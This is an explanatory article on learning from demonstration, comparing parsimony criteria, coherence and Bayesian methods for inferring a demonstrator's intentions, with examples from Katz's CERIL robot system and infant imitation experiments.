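# Choosing among explanations of a demonstration: parsimony criteria and ambiguous intent in learning from demonstration

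## One demonstration, several possible intentions

Learning from demonstration teaches a robot or a computer program a skill by showing it what to do instead of programming it. Someone carries out the task, once or many times, while the learner records what happens, and the learner then has to perform the task by itself. Researchers also call the method imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes all three as names for the same general framework. The recording, called a demonstration, consists of a sequence of actions and the states of the world in which the demonstrator took them.

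Learning from demonstration is attractive for practical reasons. In industry, experts program most robots by hand for narrow, repetitive work, and even a slight change to the task can mean bringing a trained roboticist back. *A Cognitive Robotic Imitation Learning System Based on Cause-Effect Reasoning* (Katz, 2017) proposes teaching by demonstration so that people with no robotics training can program robots themselves. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) also points out that no designer can list in advance every scene a robot will meet outside a factory.

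A demonstration shows a skill performed in one scene by one body. The learner will need that skill in other scenes, often with different arms, so it has to work out which parts of the recording mattered.

### Copying actions and inferring intentions

The most direct approach is to copy the actions by learning a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation the learner may be in. Behaviour cloning, the standard form of copying, adjusts the policy until it gives the demonstrated actions a high probability. If π(a | o) is the probability that the policy chooses action a after observation o, behaviour cloning minimises the sum of −log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of observation and action, and this sum has no term for the demonstrator's purpose.

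A policy with a very small sum can still fail in use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, attributes this largely to whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot meets when acting by itself. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) argue in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* that the main obstacle to learning from one, two or three demonstrations is instead a lack of abstraction. A recording shows what a person did in a particular scene but not why. A task can be carried out in many ways, and one sequence of actions can serve many different tasks.

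The coverage view may well be enough when demonstrations are plentiful and varied, since a large collection will probably include scenes in which different purposes lead to different actions. A learner with a single demonstration cannot rely on that variety.

The alternative to copying is to infer what the demonstrator was trying to do and then plan new actions. An intention here is a goal or task that can cause a sequence of actions or of smaller intentions. Katz built CERIL, a system that works this way, and tested it on Baxter, a two-armed robot. One of his test scenes is a docking station for hard drives. Each slot has a warning light and a switch, and the operator has to press the switch before inserting or removing a drive. A person demonstrates by clicking and dragging objects in a virtual version of the scene. The recording includes the objects and which hand moved them but no elbow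 or shoulder positions, so the robot has no arm movements to copy.

The most complicated skill CERIL learned was swapping two drives. The demonstrator took out one drive with the left hand and the other with the right, then put each into the opposite slot. Baxter's left arm has trouble reaching the slots, and the planner found no workable movement for it. Instead, the planner had the right gripper take out the first drive and hand it to the left, which set it on top of the dock. The right gripper then moved the second drive into the first drive's slot, took the first drive back from the left gripper and inserted it in the remaining slot. A robot that tried to copy the demonstrator's actions would have failed at the first left-handed reach.

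The scene, like the body, can differ between the demonstration and the robot's turn. In another trial, the person replaced a drive next to a red light, but on Baxter's turn the red light was at a different slot. CERIL matched the objects in the two scenes by colour, shape and how they were attached to each other, giving less weight to their positions. Baxter then removed the drive that now had the red light beside it.

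This flexibility requires someone to write down, before CERIL can interpret any demonstration, which intentions exist and what each can cause. Katz calls this a significant undertaking, although it needs doing only once for each kind of work.

A second way to represent a purpose is a reward function, which scores states or actions numerically according to what an agent is trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming that the demonstrator's behaviour scores at least fairly well. Unlike a policy, which specifies the action to take, a reward function scores the results and leaves the choice of action to a planner, so it can carry over to a robot with a different reach or number of arms.

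### Reasoning from effects to causes

Inferring an intention from actions is a case of abduction, which is reasoning from effects to their possible causes. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce brought the idea into modern logic in the second half of the nineteenth century. Someone who sees a wet lawn in the morning and concludes that it rained overnight is using abduction, but the lawn may be wet with dew. Unlike valid deduction, abduction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, because different causes can have the same effect.

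Davis, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCERIL*, a version of CERIL that runs on a neural network, give the problem in its smallest form. Suppose that the learner knows three relations:

- X → A, B
- Y → C
- Z → A, B, C

The arrow means "can cause". Intention X can cause actions A and B, and when it does, it produces both in that order. Suppose the learner observes A, B, C. X followed by intention Y accounts for all three actions, and so does intention Z alone. Watching the recording again will not help the learner choose between these explanations, since both predict exactly these actions in this order.

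Davis and colleagues write that the simplest or shortest explanation is usually preferred in such cases, and their program picks Z. This preference is a parsimony criterion, a rule that keeps the explanations that are simplest by some stated measure and discards the rest. Here the measure is the number of intentions, with one for Z and two for X followed by Y. Other measures exist, and they can favor different explanations. A demonstrator who intended X and then Y would have produced the same recording, so a learner that always takes the shortest explanation would misread her every time.

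One of the simplest skills that Katz taught CERIL is ambiguous too. In ten recorded steps, a person opened the dock, switched off a slot, dropped its drive into a discard bin and closed the dock. CERIL returned two explanations, each with four intentions, that differ only in the third. In one, the person meant to discard the drive, and in the other, to move it to a free spot that happened to be in the bin. Counting intentions doesn't favour either explanation, but the choice doesn't matter here because both amount to the same behaviour.

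Zandonati and colleagues consider a person who puts a mug on a coaster while keeping it upright. "Put the mug down", "put the mug on the coaster" and "put the mug on the coaster without tilting it" all describe this movement. A robot that chose the first could leave the mug anywhere on the table, and one that chose the second could spill the coffee.

### The switch example

The switch example is invented for illustration and uses the relations in Katz's robot domain. A demonstrator holding a disk drive sets it down on the docking station's cabinet, presses a switch with her freed hand, and picks the drive up again.

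In the relations for the dock, the intention to set a switch causes a single press if the hand is empty. If the hand is full, it causes three steps: put down the held object, press the switch, and take the object back. But Katz notes that the demonstrator may also set a drive down on the cabinet because they want it there. The three recorded actions therefore fit two different accounts.

In explanation S, the demonstrator has a single intention, to set the switch, and puts the drive down only to free a hand. In explanation T, the demonstrator has three intentions in sequence: to put the drive on the cabinet, to set the switch, and to take the drive back in hand.

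| Recorded action | Role under S (one intention) | Role under T (three intentions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the drive down on the cabinet | Frees the hand for the switch | Fulfils the first intention |
| Presses the switch | Sets the switch | Fulfils the second intention |
| Picks the drive up again | Returns the hand to its earlier state | Fulfils the third intention |

The relations also allow mixtures of the two readings, but S and T are the clear cases. Most people would settle on S without noticing they had made a choice. They know from outside the recording that hands are often full and that people put things down for a moment to deal with something else.

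Now suppose the robot's hand is empty and the drive sits in its slot. A robot that has learned S presses the switch and leaves the drive where it is. A robot that has learned T pulls the drive out of the slot, sets it on the cabinet, presses the switch and picks the drive back up. If the switch belongs to that slot, the T robot has also broken the dock's rule by removing the drive before pressing the switch.

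In a scene like the original, with the drive already in the hand, both robots would perform the same three actions. A teacher who tested them only in such scenes would see both succeed and could not tell that one had learned something other than what the teacher intended.

Reward functions can express the same difference. For S, it is enough to assign a score of one to every state where the switch is in the desired position and zero to all others. For T, the score must also reward keeping the drive on the cabinet and returning it to the hand. A policy cloned from this one recording contains neither score. It has an action for when the hand is full, but the data don't directly support whatever it does when the hand is empty.

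Psychologists have looked for this kind of reasoning in infants. In a 2002 experiment, Gergely, Bekkering and Király had 14-month-olds watch an adult turn on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. The infants were much less likely to copy the head touch if the adult's hands had been busy holding a blanket around her. The researchers took this to mean that the infants understood why she had used her head and saw no need to do the same, since their own hands were free. If so, the infants were using something like explanation S, in which a busy hand accounts for the odd step.

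Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, against 4 of 14 when her hands were busy. They then added a condition in which the adult wore the blanket from the start of a five-minute warm-up, so the infants could get used to it. Her hands were just as busy, but 11 of 15 infants copied her. Beisert and colleagues conclude that fewer infants copied her in the original busy-hands condition because the strange outfit distracted them, not because they reasoned about her hands.

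The groups were small, and a further test of the distraction idea, with red smileys on the table, gave an in-between result (8 of 15) that did not differ significantly from either original condition. A later study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, found no significant effect of covering the adult's hands. With the hands covered, 10 of 20 infants copied the head touch, compared with 4 of 10 when the hands were visible. The head-touch experiments are therefore weak evidence that infants make this inference, and the case for building it into robots has to rest on its benefits for robots.

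### The order of the task

Once the learner has a list of explanations that fit the demonstration, such as S and T, it narrows the list by parsimony or probability, and checks whether the remaining explanations would lead to different actions in the scenes it is likely to meet. If they would all lead to the same actions, as with the discard bin, it can use any of them. Otherwise it needs evidence that separates them, such as a second demonstration that starts with an empty hand. It may have to act before that evidence arrives, and then it needs a way of acting that does little harm if its best guess is wrong. A neural network that learns by copying skips all of these steps, and its training determines which explanation its behavior follows.

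## Narrowing the list by parsimony

The list of explanations that fit a demonstration can be too long to use. For a 39-step recording of someone stacking toy blocks into the letters "UM", Katz's program CERIL found 8,192 explanations, all of them top-level covers. A cover is a sequence of intentions that together account for every recorded action, in order. It is top-level if no higher intention in the program's knowledge base, the written record of which intentions exist and what each can cause, would explain one or more neighbouring intentions in the cover.

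A robot can act on only one explanation of a demonstration at a time, and the usual advice is to choose the simplest. Following that advice requires deciding what to count when measuring simplicity. In his 2017 dissertation, Katz compared seven parsimony criteria, any of which may still leave more than one explanation.

### Seven measures of simplicity

Two of the criteria were already common in programs that reason from effects to causes. Minimum cardinality keeps the covers with the fewest intentions. Irredundancy keeps every cover in which removing any intention would leave an action unexplained. A cover can pass this test even when a much shorter one exists.

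Covers can also be compared by depth, which is measured along causal chains. A causal chain is a path from an intention in the cover down to an action. Katz ran his larger tests on the Monroe corpus, a collection of 5,000 computer-generated plans for emergency response. In that domain, the intention to clear a car wreck can cause the intention to get patients into an ambulance, which can cause someone to drive the ambulance to the scene. Maximum depth keeps the covers with the longest chain, on the reasoning that an intention at the top of a long chain carries more information. One long chain is enough, so the rest of the cover can be shallow. Under minimax depth, the learner finds the shortest chain in each cover and keeps the covers in which that chain is longest.

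One can also draw a cover as a forest of trees, with its intentions as the roots, the recorded actions as the leaves, and any smaller intentions in between. Maximum forest size keeps the covers with the most nodes, because they contain more information under the same number of roots. Minimum forest size keeps the covers with the fewest nodes, because they rely on the fewest causal links. Both reasons seem plausible but lead to opposite choices, so plausibility isn't enough to recommend a criterion.

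Katz also introduced minimum parameters, which keeps the covers that mention the fewest distinct objects, places and settings. Suppose two explanations both have a work crew going to Mendon and then clearing a wreck. In one, the wreck is on the road from Hamlin to Rochester, and in the other, it is on the road from Mendon to Rochester. Both contain two intentions, but the Hamlin version mentions four different things and the Mendon version three. Minimum parameters keeps the Mendon version, in which the trip and the wreck look like parts of one job.

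In the switch example, explanation S accounts for all three actions by the intention to set the switch, and explanation T gives each action an intention of its own. If each intention causes its actions directly, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | What the learner counts | S | T | Explanations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cardinality | Intentions | 1 | 3 | S |
| Irredundancy | Unnecessary intentions | 0 | 0 | S and T |
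| Maximum depth | Links in the longest chain | 1 | 1 | S and T |
| Minimax depth | Links in the shortest chain | 1 | 1 | S and T |
| Minimum parameters | Distinct objects, places and settings | 2 | 5 | S |
| Minimum forest size | Nodes | 4 | 6 | S |
| Maximum forest size | Nodes | 4 | 6 | T |

S mentions only the switch and its setting, while T also mentions the drive, the cabinet and the hand.

Whether T is irredundant depends on how intentions are compared. Both explanations contain an intention to set the switch, but in S it begins with a full hand and accounts for three actions, while in T it begins with an empty hand and accounts for one. Katz's formal description of an intention includes the state of the world, so these are two different intentions and T is irredundant. A program that compared intentions by name alone would treat S as a subset of T and discard T as redundant.

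### Fewest causes or no unnecessary causes

Irredundancy comes from work on medical diagnosis. *Plausibility of Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Peng and Reggia, 1986) used parsimonious covering theory, in which a diagnosis is a set of disorders that could together cause all of a patient's symptoms. CERIL's covers adapt this idea by replacing disorders with intentions and symptoms with actions, and by making order matter.

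Peng and Reggia's smallest example has four possible disorders and a patient with two symptoms. Disorder 1 can cause both symptoms, disorders 2 and 3 can cause one each, and disorder 4 can cause neither. Ten different sets of disorders would account for the symptoms. Five remain if every disorder in a set must be a possible cause of at least one of the symptoms, a condition they call relevancy. Irredundancy leaves two, disorder 1 alone and disorders 2 and 3 together, and minimum cardinality leaves only disorder 1.

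Peng and Reggia preferred irredundancy because minimum cardinality would exclude the pair of disorders 2 and 3 even if both were very common and disorder 1 were very rare. A doctor would probably want to consider that pair. They also argued that relevancy is too loose because it allows diagnoses to include disorders that add nothing. Whether the pair is more likely than the single disorder depends on the probabilities, which none of these criteria use.

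The same worry applies to intentions. In the earlier example from Davis and colleagues, a learner that prefers the fewest intentions will choose Z over X followed by Y, even if people rarely intend Z but do X and Y every day.

However, irredundancy narrows a list of intention sequences much less than it narrows a list of diagnoses. Two disorders can both cause a fever, so a diagnosis can include a disorder whose symptoms the others already explain. In a cover, each intention accounts for its own stretch of the recording, so removing one usually leaves a gap. Katz notes that top-level covers are irredundant except in rare pathological cases, so applying the criterion to CERIL's list removes almost nothing.

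Early research on plan recognition, which infers a person's overall plan from a partial description of their actions, favoured explanations with fewer plans. Kautz and Allen (1986), in *Generalized Plan Recognition*, assumed that a person is pursuing as few top-level plans as will explain what they did. Kautz, in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition*, set out a logical basis for such conclusions, which he called "minimum covering entailment". The conclusions depend on the assumption that the person isn't doing several unrelated things at once, so they don't follow deductively from the observed actions alone.

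### Coherence as an alternative

Ng and Mooney (1990) argued that simplicity matters less than how well an explanation ties the observations together. They built ACCEL, a program that explains short texts, and illustrated this with the sentences "John was happy. The exam was easy."

ACCEL's knowledge base supported two explanations for John's happiness. He might be an optimist, which takes one assumption, or he might have succeeded in the exam, which takes two: that he studied for it and that he took it. Counting assumptions favours the first explanation, but most readers would connect the sentences and conclude that John did well in the exam.

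To capture this preference, Ng and Mooney defined a score for coherence. They draw the explanation as a graph, with arrows running from causes to effects. For each pair of observations, they count the nodes from which arrows lead to both, and an observation counts as leading to itself. They then add up these counts and scale the total by the size of the graph:

coherence = (sum of the counts for all pairs) ÷ (number of nodes × number of pairs)

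The exam explanation has seven nodes and four observations, which form six pairs: John's name, his happiness, the exam, and its being easy. The exam and its being easy each help to explain John's happiness, so two pairs have a count of one and the rest have zero. The score is 2 ÷ (7 × 6), or about 0.048. The optimist explanation connects no pair of observations, so it scores zero.

The same formula separates S from T. In S, the intention to set the switch leads to all three actions, so each of the three pairs has a count of one. With four nodes, S scores 3 ÷ (4 × 3), or 0.25. T scores zero because its three actions have three separate causes.

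Coherence also gives a learner a reason to stop looking for deeper causes. For "John went to the supermarket. He put on the uniform", the preferred explanation is that John works there. ACCEL could also explain the presence of a supermarket by assuming that someone is shopping in it, but this extra step connects nothing new, so the score falls from 0.0537 to 0.0474. Maximum depth does not discourage such steps, because it favours a cover with a longer chain whether or not the chain links any more of the actions.

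Ng and Mooney reported success on only half a dozen texts. In a 1992 thesis (abstract in the University of Texas at Austin Machine Learning Research Group's *Publications*), Ng extended the test to 50 short narratives and again found that coherence worked better than simplicity.

The result may not carry over to demonstrations. Writers put sentences next to each other for a reason, and Ng and Mooney rely on this when they discuss "John got a gun. He entered the grocery store." Under some reasonable probabilities, John is more likely to be both hunting and shopping than robbing the store, but a reader will still infer a robbery. That inference is a good one about a story but could be a serious mistake about a real customer.

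A demonstration made for teaching falls somewhere between the two. The teacher chose the actions for the learner's benefit and has a reason to leave out unrelated ones, so the case for coherence is stronger than it would be for a recording of someone's ordinary day.

Minimum parameters and coherence both favour explanations whose parts belong together, but coherence depends on shared causes, while minimum parameters depends on repeated objects and places. In the Mendon example, the two explanations have the same structure and differ only in a place name, so their coherence scores would be equal, but minimum parameters separates them. In the exam example, both explanations involve John and the exam, so counting everything mentioned would give a tie, which coherence breaks.

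### How the criteria performed

Katz tested the seven criteria on recordings whose true intentions he knew but withheld from CERIL. He measured each criterion's accuracy, which is how often the explanations it keeps include the true one, and its specificity, which is how few explanations it keeps. An ideal criterion would keep only the true explanation.

The robot test used 11 demonstrations, eight on the hard-drive dock and three with toy blocks. This table gives the number of covers left after each criterion, with demonstrations that had identical results on one line:

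| Demonstration | Steps | All top-level covers | Minimum cardinality | Irredundancy | Maximum depth | Minimax depth | Minimum parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a drive (2 demonstrations) | 7 and 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Replace a drive (4 demonstrations) | 14 or 15 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Swap two drives (2 demonstrations) | 16 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Blocks, "IL" | 24 | 256 | 1 | 256 | 256 | 256 | 1 |
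| Blocks, "AI" | 30 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |
| Blocks, "UM" | 39 | 8,192 | 1 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1 |

All the criteria in the table kept the true explanation every time. The forest criteria, which Katz left out of his specificity counts, did badly. Minimum forest size was 45% accurate, and maximum forest size never kept the true explanation.

Maximum forest size fails because CERIL can lengthen an explanation by adding intermediate moves. Its knowledge base includes an intention to move an object to a destination, and a gripper counts as a destination. Whenever a cover includes an intention to move a block to a spot on the table, CERIL can replace it with two intentions, one to move the block to the gripper and another to move it from the gripper to the spot. The longer version has more nodes, so maximum forest size always ranks it higher, but the true explanations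 generally used the direct version.

This detail probably also explains the long lists for the block demonstrations. The three totals are powers of two and double once for every three recorded steps, as they would if each block's movement had two readings. If so, the 8,192 explanations of "UM" differ mainly in how many times they mention the gripper as a stopping point. Minimum cardinality removes these extra stops because each adds an intention, and minimum parameters removes them because they introduce the gripper. The robot test is therefore narrow, since the two successful criteria mostly had to remove the same kind of unnecessary stop.

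The Monroe corpus was harder for CERIL, which exceeded the limit of ten minutes per plan on 162 of the 5,000 plans. For another 42, its list lacked the recorded true explanation, apparently because of errors in the corpus. Katz measured accuracy on the remaining 4,796.

In the original corpus, every plan carries out a single top-level intention. Teachers often demonstrate a new sequence of several intentions, so Katz made a second version of the corpus by removing the topmost intentions from the knowledge base. CERIL then had to explain the same actions with a sequence of lower-level intentions. Katz measured accuracy on 2,861 of these modified plans.

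| Criterion | Accuracy, robot demonstrations | Accuracy, original corpus | Accuracy, modified corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cardinality | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Irredundancy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum depth | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Minimax depth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Minimum parameters | 100% | 93.1% | 95.2% |
| Minimum forest size | 45% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| Maximum forest size | 0% | 43.5% | 82.6% |

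The irredundancy figures come from fewer plans, 3,397 in the original corpus and 2,470 in the modified one, because the program often failed to finish within its five-minute limit. Testing for irredundancy requires comparing covers in pairs to see whether one contains another. The other criteria need only two passes through the list, one to find the best value and one to collect the covers that have it.

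Minimum parameters is less accurate than the older criteria, but on the modified corpus it narrowed the list more than minimum cardinality did. On the original corpus, minimum cardinality left a single cover in 80.6% of plans and at most 12 in 90%. On the modified corpus, it left more than 100 covers in 42.3% of plans, and sometimes thousands. Minimum parameters left one cover in 56.9% of the modified plans and at most 16 in 90.4%.

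Minimum cardinality narrows the list poorly on the modified corpus because many explanations differ only in their details. For instance, a call to the federal emergency agency can come from an intention to clean up a hazard on a road between two places. If the recording does not identify the road, every pair of places gives another explanation. Two such calls in one plan multiply the possibilities, and all the resulting covers contain the same number of intentions. Minimum parameters can still rule out covers that include unrelated places.

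Katz writes in the dissertation's abstract that the new criterion compares favourably with more traditional ones. That is fair for the modified corpus, where the new criterion had far better specificity and lost only about 5% in accuracy. On the original corpus, minimum cardinality was more accurate and usually left just one explanation, so there was little reason to replace it.

### What the accuracy figures can show

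A criterion that discards nothing will always keep the true explanation if it was on the list. In the robot test, irredundancy and minimax depth kept every cover for every demonstration, so their perfect accuracy there is no evidence that they can choose among explanations. Katz similarly suggests that irredundancy may be very accurate only because it is so unspecific.

Specificity matters because the robot eventually has to choose one cover. If a criterion leaves more than 100 covers and the robot chooses among them at random, its chance of choosing the true one is below 1%, however accurate the criterion is. The robot may still behave correctly if the remaining covers lead to the same behaviour, as with the two readings of a discarded drive, but Katz's accuracy measure doesn't test for that.

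The perfect score for minimum cardinality on the original corpus was also inevitable. Every true explanation in that corpus consists of one intention, and no cover can have fewer, so minimum cardinality could not discard the true explanation. Its specificity on the same corpus is more informative, because the test design did not guarantee that only one single-intention cover would remain.

Minimum parameters had no such protection and eliminated the true explanation in 332 of the 4,796 original plans. This may be because of how it counts parameters. If a person intends something that involves several unrelated places, a false explanation that uses the same place twice will look simpler.

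The modified corpus is a fairer test of minimum cardinality, but many of its plans have no single clearly correct explanation. After removing the topmost intentions, Katz used the sequence of intentions one level down as each plan's new true explanation. For these plans, the knowledge base still contained some other higher intention that could explain part of the sequence, so the sequence was no longer a top-level cover.

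He left these 2,139 plans, 43% of the corpus, out of the accuracy test. They are the plans whose parts a learner could regroup under a different purpose, which is the ambiguity a criterion has to deal with. The 95.2% accuracy for minimum parameters may not hold for them. The specificity figures come from 4,842 plans, including many without an accuracy result, so the two sets of figures describe different samples.

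### Simplicity depends on how the knowledge is written

The modified corpus kept the same actions as the original and changed only the knowledge base, but this changed which criterion was most useful. An explanation that required one intention before the change could require several afterwards.

Ng and Mooney showed the same effect by rewriting the rules behind the exam example. In their revised version, John can succeed in an easy exam without studying, and an optimist also has to be wealthy to be happy. The optimist explanation, previously the simpler one, now needs two assumptions, while the exam explanation needs only one. The coherence scores hardly change, with the exam explanation rising from 0.048 to 0.056 and the optimist explanation staying at zero. Ng and Mooney conclude that coherence is less vulnerable to such rewriting but not immune, because adding or removing a link between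 two observations changes the score.

A knowledge-base author could undo the result in the switch example just as easily. If technicians often rest a drive on the cabinet to check it while they change a switch, the author might add this routine as a single intention that causes the three in T. The routine then explains the recording with one intention, the same number as S, so minimum cardinality can no longer choose between them. The result changes because the author has grouped three intentions under one name, even though nothing about the demonstrator has changed.

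A count of intentions therefore partly measures which activities the author thought worth naming. That can be useful, because people tend to name what they do often, so a named routine may well be more common than an arbitrary sequence of steps. But an author may also name a rare emergency procedure because it is important. Katz acknowledges that other encodings of his two domains might give different results and proposes experiments to measure how much the encoding matters.

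### Choosing and combining criteria

Minimum cardinality is a sensible first choice when the knowledge base has a single intention for every task a teacher might show. A robot that has to learn new sequences of intentions will probably need minimum parameters as well, because many explanations of the same length may remain. The results don't support using either forest criterion. Irredundancy rarely rules out the correct explanation, but on top-level covers it rules out few others and takes longer to compute.

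Katz suggests combining criteria, for example minimum parameters first and then minimum cardinality. The opposite order looks safer. If some cover is best on both measures, either order leaves exactly the covers that are best on both. Otherwise, the first criterion takes priority. On the modified corpus, minimum cardinality discarded the true explanation in 2 of 2,861 plans, and minimum parameters did so in 137. Putting minimum cardinality first could therefore have lost at most two more true explanations than Katz's order, and it might have saved some of the 137.

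A learner that can ask questions or watch another demonstration doesn't have to discard any explanations this early. It can rank them by minimum parameters, test the highest-ranked ones first, and keep the rest. The learner can then still choose a true explanation that ranked low at first, once it has more evidence.

Checking the knowledge base before choosing a criterion is also worthwhile. If the gripper detour accounts for most of the explanations of the block demonstrations, a rule that a gripper cannot be a final destination while the object is still on its way somewhere else would remove thousands of explanations from the "UM" list before any criterion is applied. A few recordings with known intentions are enough to reveal such unnecessary explanations, if the developer checks how many explanations remain as well as the accuracy.

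## Weighing explanations by probability

Counting intentions ignores how common each intention is and whether the demonstrator had an easier way to carry it out. Bayes' rule takes account of both. For an explanation E and a demonstration D,

P(E | D) ∝ P(E) × P(D | E)

P(E) is the prior, the probability of the explanation before the learner sees the demonstration. P(D | E) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that intention would have acted as the demonstration shows. The learner multiplies the two for every explanation, then scales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior, P(E | D). An improbable explanation stays on the list with a small probability, whereas a parsimony criterion would have discarded it.

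### A demonstrator who tends to be efficient

To calculate a likelihood, the learner needs a model of how people turn intentions into actions. The usual model assumes that they tend to choose efficient actions but sometimes don't. It gives the probability of action a, for a demonstrator with goal G in situation s, by the softmax or Boltzmann formula:

P(a | s, G) = exp(β × V(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × V(a′)) over all available actions a′)

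V(a) is the value of action a, which in simple cases is minus the expected cost of reaching the goal that way. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the action with the highest value.

How likely the demonstrator is to choose one option over another depends only on the difference in their values. If one way of reaching the goal takes two more steps than another, the demonstrator is exp(2β) times as likely to take the shorter one. That is about 7 times at β = 1 and about 400 times at β = 3.

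In the switch example, explanation S is that the demonstrator only wanted to set the switch, and explanation T is that she also wanted the drive on the cabinet for its own sake. Suppose that people usually put things down to free their hands, so the prior odds of S to T are 20 to 1. The posterior then depends on what else she could have done:

| Scene | Likelihood under S | Likelihood under T | Posterior odds, S to T | Probability of S |
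|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drive needs both hands | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Her other hand is free | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.22 to 1 | 18% |

If the drive needs both hands, she has to put it down to reach the switch, whichever explanation is true. The recording then doesn't favor either S or T, so the choice between them depends on the prior. If she has a free hand, someone who only wanted to set the switch would almost certainly have pressed it with that hand, so putting the drive down is strong evidence for T.

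The softmax formula gives the 0.01 figure at β = 2.3 if S allows two options, a single press or the three-step detour. Minimum cardinality would pick S, the simplest explanation, in both scenes because it does not account for the free hand, even though S is not the most probable explanation in the second scene.

### When the simplest explanation is the most probable

In their 1986 analysis of diagnosis, Peng and Reggia examined when a parsimony criterion is sure to keep the most probable explanation. For minimum cardinality, they required that all disorders be rare and about equally likely, and that the links from disorders to symptoms be strong.

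If disorders occur independently, adding one to a diagnosis multiplies the diagnosis's prior probability by the odds of that disorder. When each disorder has a probability of 1%, every extra disorder makes the diagnosis 99 times less probable a priori. A two-disorder diagnosis can match a one-disorder rival only if it makes the symptoms 99 times as likely, which is impossible when the causal links are strong. For example, if a single disorder causes each of two symptoms 80% of the time, the likelihood of both symptoms is 0.64. Since a likelihood can't exceed 1, no other diagnosis can make the symptoms more than about 1.6 times as likely.

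The single disorder loses this protection if it rarely causes the symptoms. Suppose it causes each symptom only 5% of the time, while the other two disorders each cause their own symptom 90% of the time. The likelihoods are 0.0025 and 0.81, a ratio of 324, so the pair is more probable. Unequal priors can have the same effect. If the single disorder has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and the others 1 in 20 each, the pair is 25 times as probable before the symptoms are considered.

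In the switch example, the link is weak when the demonstrator has a free hand, because wanting to set a switch rarely leads someone to put down a drive that isn't in the way.

Independence is also doubtful for intentions. Someone who puts a drive on a cabinet will usually want it back, so the first and third intentions in T tend to occur together. Multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate T's probability.

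Weighing explanations by probability also favors specific ones. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, describe a computer that prints either even numbers or powers of two. If it prints 16 and 64, both rules allow these numbers, but the second makes them much less of a coincidence. If the computer picks at random from the numbers 2 to 100, there are 50 even numbers and only six powers of two, so the second rule makes this output about 69 times as likely.

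Statisticians call this effect the Bayesian Occam's razor. It penalises an explanation for allowing outcomes that did not happen. It can favour an explanation with more parts if the extra parts predict details of the recording that would otherwise be put down to chance.

### How adults infer goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way. Inverse planning means running a model of planning backwards, from the actions to the goal that would make them sensible. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and were told that the dot was an intelligent alien.

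In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of an alien walking through a maze. Each maze had three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. When the alien walked around a wall with a gap, participants gave a lower rating to goal B, which lay on the far side of the gap. When the wall was solid, the same route did not lower B's rating, because the alien had no shorter way to get there. The gap plays the same role here as the free hand in the switch example.

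In the second experiment, 16 other people saw the whole route and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The third experiment is the closest to the choice between S and T. Its 23 participants saw up to four routes to a single marked goal and then predicted the alien's route from a new starting point. They could choose a direct route or one that passed through a suspected intermediate stop.

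People inferred a stop when the alien took an indirect route with no wall in the way, but not when a wall explained the bend. The inference was stronger when the detour was longer and when routes from different starting points passed through the same spot.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that looks only at the latest movement. The table gives the correlation of each with people's average judgements, after cross-validation to allow for differences in complexity:

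| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments. It failed mainly where the latest steps fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier part of the route favoured one. In those trials, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B if the alien had gone around the wall, while the rule's ratings for the two goals were about the same.

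The third experiment is better evidence for inverse planning because the models differ greatly there. But the version that fitted best was different from the one that fitted best in the first two experiments. Inverse planning fitted people's judgements well only when it included the right kind of goal, and the participants knew in advance that the alien was pursuing a goal of that kind.

### Whether infants do the same

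Gergely, Bekkering and Király's head-touch experiment has the same structure, because an adult who uses her head when her hands are free probably meant to use it. In the original study, 69% of the 14-month-olds copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, compared with 21% when her hands were busy.

Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, tested the idea on younger infants with a different task. An adult made a toy dog walk up to the door of a cardboard house, pause, and jump in through the chimney. The door was locked during the demonstration for half of the 32 infants and open for the rest. It was always open when the infants took their turn.

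Thirteen of the 16 infants who had seen the open door (81%) used the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen the locked door (44%). The difference was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.03), but it came mainly from the second of two trials. The groups did not differ significantly in the first.

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. Schwier and colleagues conclude that infants understand other people's intentions as choices between plans. Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants judge whether an action is efficient, without needing to think about the adult's mind. Either ability would produce the pattern that Bayes' rule predicts.

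Beisert and colleagues attributed the original result to infants being distracted by the adult's strange blanket. This account is a more serious challenge because it involves no judgement of efficiency. But it doesn't easily explain the toy house results, since the dog made the same movements in both conditions and nobody wore anything odd.

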